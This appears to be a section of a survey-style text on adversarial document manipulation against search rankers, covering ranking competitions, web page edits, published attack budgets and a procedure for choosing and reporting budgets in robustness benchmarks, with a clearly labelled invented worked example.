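Ranking competitions provide some evidence on relevance, because assessors judge documents that people have edited to win. In *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (Raifer, Raiber and colleagues, 2017), students competed by writing documents for given queries, then revised them after seeing the rankings. The students didn't know how the ranker worked, and they gradually made their documents more like the previous winning documents.

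Raifer and colleagues explain this strategy with a model that places every possible document on a line from 0 to 1, for example by how often it uses the query's words. They assume that the ranker's score has a single peak and falls on either side of it. If a document at 0.7 beats one at 0.4, the peak can't be below 0.4, because the score would then fall from 0.4 to 0.7 and the document at 0.4 would win. The losing author should therefore move their document towards the winner.

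How far authors move their documents depends on the penalty for editing, which in the model is small but grows with the distance between the old and new versions. The researchers prove that the authors are in equilibrium if each publishes the nearest document that could still be at the peak. Equilibrium here means that each author minimises the regret they could feel on learning the true ranking function, given what the others do.

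The model therefore predicts that an author will make the smallest edit that might win, not the largest the rules allow. An attack that must always use its full budget imitates such an author poorly. The prediction depends on the ranker having a single peak. The competition's ranker didn't have one, but the students' gradual changes were consistent with the prediction.

*Ranking Robustness Under Adversarial Document Manipulations* (Goren, Kurland and colleagues, 2018) describes the competition, which ran for eight rounds with 52 students, 31 queries and five or six students per query. Good ranks earned bonus points towards the course grade. Documents could have up to 150 terms, and students could rewrite them completely between rounds, so the budget was effectively the whole document.

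Of the 1,279 documents in the dataset, 897 are unique. Students probably resubmitted many of the others without changes, although some could be copies of a rival's text. If all 382 repeats were unchanged resubmissions, students made no edits in about a third of their 1,092 chances to revise. Real competitors may therefore often use none of their edit budget, perhaps because they are already winning.

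Assessors judged 1,113 of the documents relevant, or 87%. A document that rose in rank was therefore often overtaking other relevant documents, which is not an obvious error by the ranker. However, the share of relevant documents fell over the rounds. Students received some general encouragement to keep their documents relevant but had no other incentive to do so, and the competition penalised a document for spam or keyword stuffing only if at least four of five annotators objected to it.

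### Measuring edits by their effect on the ranker's inputs

Goren and colleagues measured the size of the students' edits, but not in words. Their rankers represent each document as a list of 26 numbers, such as measures of how well it matches the query. The size of an edit is the distance between the old and new lists. For a ranker that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results,

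change in score ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖v‖,

where ‖w‖ is the overall size of the weights and ‖v‖ is the size of the edit. Training that keeps the weights small therefore limits how much an edit of a given size can change the score. In the competition data, such training did make rankings more stable, and similar restrictions also helped a more complex ranker built from decision trees.

Their measure of instability also takes edit size into account. When two documents swap places, the swap counts as 1/(1 + δ), where δ is the combined size of the edits to both documents. A swap counts as 0.5 when δ is 1 and as 0.2 when δ is 4. Two rankers with the same number of swaps can thus get different results if one reacts to smaller edits.

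This unit can't be converted into a word budget, because adding one query term may change several of the 26 numbers, while replacing ten unrelated words may change hardly any. It measures the size of an edit for that ranker rather than for a reader.

*Are Neural Ranking Models Robust?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) later tested neural rankers on the same students' documents. Across five kinds of robustness test, including document manipulation, the neural models were less robust than older methods in most cases. By contrast, *Competitive Retrieval* (2024), a competition in which each author tried to rank well for several queries at once, found promotion harder against a neural ranker than against one based on hand-designed features. The two results aren't directly comparable, because ranking well for several queries is a harder goal.

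### Changes to real web pages

Students working for bonus points may behave differently from website owners. In *Studying Ranking-Incentivized Web Dynamics*, Vasilisky, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2020) looked for the same patterns in real pages. They started with 9,986 pages that ranked highly for 200 queries in a 2009 web collection and found 2008 versions of 74.4% of them in the Internet Archive.

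Over time, the pages used more of the queries' words and fewer common words such as "the" and "of". When a page rose to first place after at least three months in lower positions, it had become more similar to the previous month's winner. All of this matches the student competitions. Vasilisky and colleagues stress that they have no direct evidence that the owners were trying to rank for these queries.

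The researchers selected pages whose 2009 versions matched the queries well, which could by itself produce part of the pattern. Even if owners had edited at random, the selected pages would tend to be those that had gained query words, so their earlier versions would contain fewer. The researchers also removed pages with poor scores from a spam classifier, which excluded some of the crudest manipulation.

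The study graphs the average similarity between old and new versions but doesn't count changed words. Archived copies are also irregular, with a median of two earlier versions per page. The difference between two copies may combine several edits, including routine updates unrelated to search. The data therefore can't establish how many words a website owner typically changes in one edit.

### Language models as competitors

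Recent work replaces the students with language models. *CSP* (2025) simulates ranking competitions with models as the authors, and *RLRF* (2025) trains models to compete over many rounds, using the ranker's responses as feedback. *RLRF* reports that earlier models, given only a few examples, had matched human authors in a single round, and that its trained models outperformed models prompted this way. These results compare ranks, so they don't show whether the models won with small edits or complete rewrites.

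The ranking rule may also affect how much competitors edit their documents. *Search results diversification in competitive search* (Mordo, Reinman and colleagues, 2025) studies rankers that reward variety among the results as well as relevance. A near-copy of the winner adds little variety, so authors should have less reason to make small edits that bring their documents closer to it and more reason to write something different.

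None of these competitions measures how website owners edit pages to influence AI search services that write their own answers. The student and web data predate these services, and simulated authors may not behave like businesses that risk losing customers over a badly written page. But simulations keep every version of every document, so researchers could count the words changed in each round and compare those counts with the budgets in attack studies.

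## How to select and report budgets for a benchmark

Budgets in published attacks on ranking models range from one word to enough edits to rewrite a whole passage. The table gives examples, with each budget's approximate share of an average text in brackets.

| Attack | Budget | Average text | Target documents | Goal and success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karmakar and colleagues, gradient-guided | 1 word (2%) | 58 words | Top 100 results | Any rise, 59.5–91.0% |
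| Raval and Verma, free replacements | 1, 3 or 5 words (2–9%) | 58 words | Relevant passages in lists of 50 | Any fall, 100% |
| PRADA on passages | 20 tokens (34%) | 58 words | Ranks 11–100 | Any rise, 91.4% |
| PRADA on documents | 50 tokens (4%) | 1,129 words | Ranks 11–100 | Any rise, 96.7% |
| RL-MARA | 25 words (2%) | 1,129 words | Ranks 96–100 | Any rise, 98.9% |
| EMPRA | One sentence | 58 words | Ranks 996–1,000 | Top ten, 64.9% |
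| *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, word swaps | 512 edit steps | Passages | Irrelevant passages | First place |

These success rates can't be compared directly. EMPRA's 64.9% is lower than PRADA's 91.4%, but every EMPRA success moved a passage up at least 986 places, while a PRADA success may have moved one up by only one place. A budget of about 2% of an average text is 25 words for RL-MARA but one word for the one-word attack.

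The goal can also vary within a study. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* counts a word-swapping attack as successful only if an irrelevant passage reaches first place. When the same study inserts an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage, it counts any increase in the passage's score as a success.

### What the BestIR benchmark fixes

The survey by Liu and colleagues comes with BestIR, a benchmark that collects existing datasets for testing the robustness of search models. Of the twelve datasets that concern adversarial attacks, five are general collections, including MS MARCO and Natural Questions. Three add small sets of test queries, such as the 43 from the 2019 TREC track, and four come from research on ranking manipulation.

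BestIR therefore gives researchers the same texts and queries to attack. As the survey describes it, the benchmark doesn't set a budget, an attack, a target model or a rule for choosing target documents. About that choice, the survey says only that researchers usually sample some documents from each query's ranked list. Two teams using BestIR's MS MARCO passages could produce any two of the passage results in the table above.

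Two of the datasets come with edits already made, so an evaluator can measure the size of the edits but can't vary it. One contains the documents from the student ranking competition, and the other contains altered MS MARCO passages for testing detectors.

The survey's formal definition of robustness doesn't limit the edits either. It calls a ranker δ-robust if a ranking measure changes by at most δ between the original test data and the attacked data. Liu and colleagues say that δ, the limit on acceptable damage, depends on the application. A benchmark also needs a limit on the edits.

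### Five ways to set a budget

A single fixed budget takes the least computation and gives each model one score. It works best when a real rule sets the budget, for example if a marketplace lets sellers add a 20-word description. It is also common in published work. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) checked 22 papers from three machine learning conferences and found that 12 reported results at only one budget. The main weakness is that developers may tune their defences to that budget. On two image datasets, Risse and colleagues found that a defended model's error curve changed slope near the budget used in training. They suggest that the training may have moved the model's decision boundaries just beyond that budget.

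Testing many budgets and plotting attack success against budget avoids dependence on one number. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer proposed such curves for classifiers in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) because they considered the choice of a single limit somewhat arbitrary. A curve is the best choice for comparing models, but it takes much more computation and may not identify a single best model. Its shape also depends on the unit used to measure the budget. If a successful attack requires changing exactly 5% of the words in every document, the curve jumps from 0% to 100% at a budget of 5%, but it rises gradually if the budget is a word count, because 5% is more words in a longer document.

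An evaluator can instead find the smallest budget at which an attack succeeds on each document. This is most useful when the attack can search for small edits directly. However, the result depends heavily on the attack. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) attacked a defended model of handwritten digits and found a median minimum change of 1.15 in Euclidean length, while an established attack had found 3.24.

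Averages of the minimum change can also mislead if they leave out failed attacks. Zhang and colleagues average over successful attacks only. In one of their tests, an attack with an average change of 4.63 succeeded on 1% of images, while one with an average of 10.26 succeeded on 12%. A median that counts the change for each failed attack as infinitely large avoids this problem. For text, the attacker's goal should also be hard enough for the minimum to vary. If one word can raise 91% of passages, the median minimum for any rise is one word, and a stronger attack couldn't lower it.

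A similarity limit is most useful for comparing different kinds of edit, such as synonyms, added sentences and full rewrites, because the same word count means something different for each. Its weakness is that the program measuring similarity can give misleading scores. When Karmakar and colleagues ran PRADA on passages, the altered versions averaged 0.85 to 0.89 in similarity, about the same as the 0.88 for full documents with repeated query terms. A minimum of 0.88 could therefore reject many synonym edits to passages and accept obvious spam in documents. A similarity limit works better alongside a word limit than in place of one.

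The last option is to tune the budget until the best attack succeeds about half the time. Brendel and colleagues did this for each image classifier so that the attacks they were comparing would not all score near 0% or 100%. Their budgets ranged from 0.33 of the pixel range for the digit classifier to 0.0006 for an undefended classifier of ordinary photographs. At 0.33, their attack reduced the digit classifier's accuracy to 49.1%, while a standard gradient attack reduced it to 60.1%.

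Tuning the budget until about half of attacks succeed is unsuitable for comparing models, because a strong model gets a larger budget until its success rate matches a weak model's. The tuned budget is still informative because it estimates the median minimum successful budget. Word budgets may be too coarse to tune. If attacks with a one-word budget already succeed 91% of the time, the evaluator needs a harder goal or harder targets to bring the rate near half.

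### How two models can change places

Suppose that half of the passages ranked by model A need one changed word to reach the top ten, and the other half need ten changed words. For model B, every passage needs two. With a one-word budget, the best attack succeeds on 50% of A's passages and none of B's, so B is more robust. With a two-word budget, it succeeds on all of B's passages but still only 50% of A's, so A is more robust.

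Risse and colleagues found similar reversals among real CIFAR-10 image classifiers. The table shows the error rates under attack for a model with ordinary adversarial training and one with a provable defence, which trains the model against a calculated worst case.

| Limit per pixel | Adversarial training | Provable defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 38% | 43% |
| 4/255 | 68% | 57% |
| 8/255 | 92% | 73% |

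The four defended models ranked in a different order at each of the three limits, and the adversarially trained model went from best to worst. These error rates include images that a model misclassified before any attack, so part of the provable defence's higher error at 1/255 may not be due to the attack. The attacks may also come closer to the true worst case for some models than for others.

Risse and colleagues also prove that curves can cross any number of times. For any two separate, finite sets of limits, they construct data and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every limit in one set and the other at every limit in the other set. Testing a few limits therefore can't rule out a reversal at the limits in between. Word budgets are whole numbers, so if the largest acceptable edit is five words, an evaluator can avoid gaps by testing every budget from zero to five.

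### A procedure for choosing budgets

The table lists the steps in order and separates those that rest on evidence from those that require judgement.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Name the attacker, the stages of the search system under attack and the permitted edits | Evidence that access and type of edit change success at the same budget. The choice of attacker is a judgement |
| 2. Record each budget in words and as a percentage of the text | Arithmetic |
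| 3. Set the upper limit from people's judgements of meaning and relevance | Evidence that automatic scores miss changes in meaning. The acceptable rate of change is a judgement |
| 4. Test zero, one and a widening series of budgets, plus one very large budget | Logical argument for the very large budget. The spacing is a judgement |
| 5. Give the attack enough search at every budget | Evidence from attacks on text and images |
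| 6. Keep the best result so far if the attacker could recognise it | Proof that this prevents a fall. What the attacker can see is a judgement |
| 7. Choose the headline budget before comparing models | Proof and evidence from image classifiers. Applying it to text rankers is a judgement |

The description of the attacker should specify whether they see the model's parameters, its scores, its rankings or none of these. It should also give the number of queries they may send and specify whether an edited document must pass first-stage retrieval again. "Up to five words" does not fully describe the permitted edits, because replacing five words with synonyms and inserting five query terms are different attacks.

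### Setting the upper limit

The upper limit should exclude edits that often change the correct answer. For classifiers, Risse and colleagues measured the distance between the closest images with different labels, defining distance as the largest difference in any pixel. This distance was 0.88 of the pixel range for handwritten digits, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for German traffic signs. They conclude that a limit of 0.3 is reasonable for the digits but impossible for the traffic signs.

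Conflicts can begin at half these distances. If two traffic signs differ by 0.07, an attacker can change each by 0.035 and produce the same picture. Any classifier must then be wrong about at least one of the originals.

The corresponding distance for a search result is the smallest number of word changes that would make an irrelevant passage relevant. This can be as small as one. If the query asks when the Eiffel Tower opened and a passage says it opened "in spring", replacing "spring" with "1889" supplies the answer. Any word limit above zero therefore allows some edits that make a passage relevant, and the evaluator has to estimate how common they are.

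One way to set the upper limit is to attack a model that isn't part of the comparison and show assessors a sample of edits at each budget. Assessors should grade the original and edited passages separately for relevance, without knowing which is which, then compare each pair and judge whether the meaning has changed. The sample should also include unaltered passages shown twice, because assessors don't always give the same text the same grade. The limit could be the largest budget at which the share of edited passages whose relevance grade rises exceeds the share for unaltered passages by at most five percentage points. No experiment establishes five points as the right tolerance, so benchmark designers should report the tolerance they chose.

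### Spacing the budgets and giving the attack enough search

Budgets of 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 words are a practical series for short passages. The steps are small at first because the first edit often has the largest effect. The series can include budgets above the assessors' limit to show the shape of the curve, but the headline result shouldn't come from them.

A budget of zero shows the measure's value before any attack. Göpfert and colleagues distinguish a curve that counts every error from one that counts only changed outputs; the second always starts at zero. In ranking, the top-K rate can start above zero if some targets are already in the top K. A zero-word test also shows whether the same text changes rank from one run to the next, which may happen in rankers that average scores over random copies of a document.

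The very large budget tests whether the attack itself works, as Carlini and colleagues recommend. If the ranker scores each passage separately and an attack fails even when it can replace every word, the attack is too weak for its failures at smaller budgets to be evidence of robustness.

A benchmark should limit how much an attack searches separately from how many words it may change. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, each word-swapping attack scores up to 256 candidate texts per step for up to 512 steps, or about 131,000 texts per target. Weaker attacks in that study could make models look more robust than they were. However, raising the step limit in this design also allows more edits. To keep the two separate, an evaluator should use the same number of queries for every word budget, chosen by doubling the number until attack success at the largest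 budget stops rising.

The evaluator should choose the number of words, the goal, the value of K, the target documents and the number of queries for the headline result before seeing the models' results. If developers trained a model against 20-word edits, the curve should continue past 20 words to show whether the model's protection stops there.

### What to report

For every budget, a benchmark should publish:

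- the attack success rate, rank displacement and top-K rate, both overall and by starting rank
- the number and percentage of words that the attack actually changed
- the attacker's queries to the ranker, including those spent on rejected edits and on training a surrogate
- the share of edited documents that a filter or the first stage removed
- a 95% interval for each success rate and for each difference between models

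Reporting success by starting rank is useful because attacks on text often work best on documents in the middle of the list. Karmakar and colleagues report success in bands of about ten ranks and leave out the top ten results, which have little room to rise. Narrow bands require many queries, since even 200 queries with one target document per band give only 200 documents in each band.

The evaluator should also release each document's starting rank and its final rank at every budget. Other researchers can then calculate minimum successful budgets, choose a different K or combine the results with those of a new attack. If a certificate covers the same edits and goal, the evaluator can plot its upper limit on worst-case success above the measured curve.

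### Uncertainty when documents share a query

Suppose an attack succeeds on 95% of 1,800 targets. If the targets are independent, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,800) = 0.010,

or about one percentage point in either direction. This is too small if the 1,800 targets are nine documents for each of 200 queries, because documents for the same query tend to succeed or fail together.

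Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two documents for the same query. With m documents per query, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For m = 9, this gives the following margins.

| Correlation, ρ | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 0 | ±1.0 points |
| 0.2 | ±1.6 points |
| 0.5 | ±2.3 points |
| 1 | ±3.0 points |

An evaluator doesn't need to know ρ to calculate an interval. They can draw 200 queries at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and include all nine documents each time they draw a query. They then calculate the success rate and repeat the process, say, 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. To compare two models, they should use the same drawn queries for both and record the difference in success rate each time.

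Adding queries narrows the margin of error more than adding documents to the same queries. With 1,800 queries and one document for each, the margin is one point whatever the value of ρ. An attack on 90 passages for each of the 43 queries from the 2019 TREC track would have more targets (3,870), but at 91% success its margin could be anywhere from 0.9 points, if outcomes are independent across passages, to 8.6 points, if the attack always succeeds or fails on all of a query's passages together. With only 43 queries, the interval is also a rough estimate.

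Resampling queries doesn't capture randomness in the attack, so the evaluator should also repeat the attack with different random choices. Brendel and colleagues ran theirs five times on each image.

In a benchmark with several datasets, queries are also grouped by dataset, and the datasets differ in size and difficulty. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) compares search quality across 30 datasets using linear mixed-effects models, a type of regression that estimates differences between datasets separately from differences between retrievers. The same approach could suit attack results, though the paper doesn't apply it to them.

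### A worked example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator wants to compare two re-rankers, A and B, on 60-word passages. The attacker is a website owner who can see a passage's rank after each edit and may replace words with any others. The evaluator uses 200 queries with nine target passages each, one from each block of ten ranks from 11 to 100.

Before testing A or B, the evaluator attacks a third re-ranker and asks assessors to grade the edited passages. When assessors read unaltered passages a second time, they give 3% of them a higher relevance grade. For edited passages, the share is 4% with a budget of two words, 7% with five and 14% with ten. The evaluator tolerates up to five percentage points above the 3%, so the limit is five words. The evaluator uses this as the headline budget and makes any rise in rank the main goal of the attack.

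The evaluator first allows 2,000 queries per passage. Against B, the attack succeeds on 83% of passages with ten words but only 81% with twenty. With twenty words, success rises to 87% at 4,000 queries and 89% at 8,000. It stays at 89% at 16,000, so the evaluator uses 8,000 queries at every budget for both models. Since the attacker can see the rank, the evaluator also keeps the best result from smaller budgets.

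| Words changed at most | Share of passage | A: raised | B: raised | A: top ten | B: top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 40% | 58% | 5% | 11% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 55% | 66% | 9% | 14% |
| 5 (headline) | 8.3% | 78% | 75% | 20% | 18% |
| 10 | 16.7% | 92% | 83% | 38% | 24% |
| 20 | 33.3% | 98% | 89% | 57% | 31% |
| 60 (check) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

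Model A is more robust at one and two words, and model B at ten and twenty. At the headline budget of five words, the share of passages that the attack raises is 3 percentage points higher for A than for B. Treating all passages as independent gives an interval of 0.2 to 5.8 points for this difference, which would make B appear more robust. Resampling whole queries gives an interval of −1 to 7 points, so the benchmark doesn't establish which model is more robust at five words. Testing three and four words would show more precisely where the curves cross.

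The other ways of setting a budget would lead to different conclusions. The median minimum budget for any rise in rank is two words for A and one for B, which favours A. For reaching the top ten, the median is between 11 and 20 words for A and above 20 for B, which favours B. If the evaluator tuned each model's budget to about 50% attack success, A would get two words and B one. Attacks would then succeed 55% of the time on A and 58% on B, so the models would look almost equally robust.

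The results at five words also vary by starting rank.

| Starting rank | A: raised | B: raised | A: places gained | B: places gained | A: top ten | B: top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–40 | 70% | 68% | 11 | 10 | 41% | 39% |
| 41–70 | 88% | 84% | 24 | 21 | 14% | 11% |
| 71–100 | 76% | 73% | 21 | 18 | 5% | 4% |

Passages in the middle of the list rise most often, but those that start near the top are far more likely to reach the first page. The attack changes an average of 3.1 words in A's passages and 3.4 in B's, so it often stops before using the whole budget.

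Testing each model on 1,800 passages at six budgets above zero, with 8,000 queries per passage at each budget, requires 86.4 million scores, which would take 24 hours at 1,000 scores a second. Testing the very large budget on only a small sample of passages would save time and still be enough to check whether the attack works.

### Diagnosing a curve that falls

If success falls as the budget grows, the evaluator can use the following checks to find the cause. The quickest ones come first.

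| Check | Likely cause if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Did the similarity limit, the model or the competing documents also change? | The results come from different tests |
| Does the fall disappear when every budget uses the same documents? | Chance differences between samples |
| Did the attack find a better version than the one it returned? | The attack has to spend its whole budget |
| Did filters, input limits or the first stage remove more of the larger edits? | The attack optimises for only part of the search system |
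| Does the quantity that the attack optimises still improve? | The attack and the evaluator use different goals |
| Does the surrogate's score rise while the target model's score falls? | The edits work only on the surrogate |
| Does doubling the queries at the larger budget reduce the fall? | The attack has too little search |

More than one cause may apply. If none of the checks explains the fall, the evaluator should try a different search method.

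Keeping the best result so far removes any drop in the curve, whatever its cause. The corrected curve can't be used to find that cause, so the evaluator should also save the uncorrected one.
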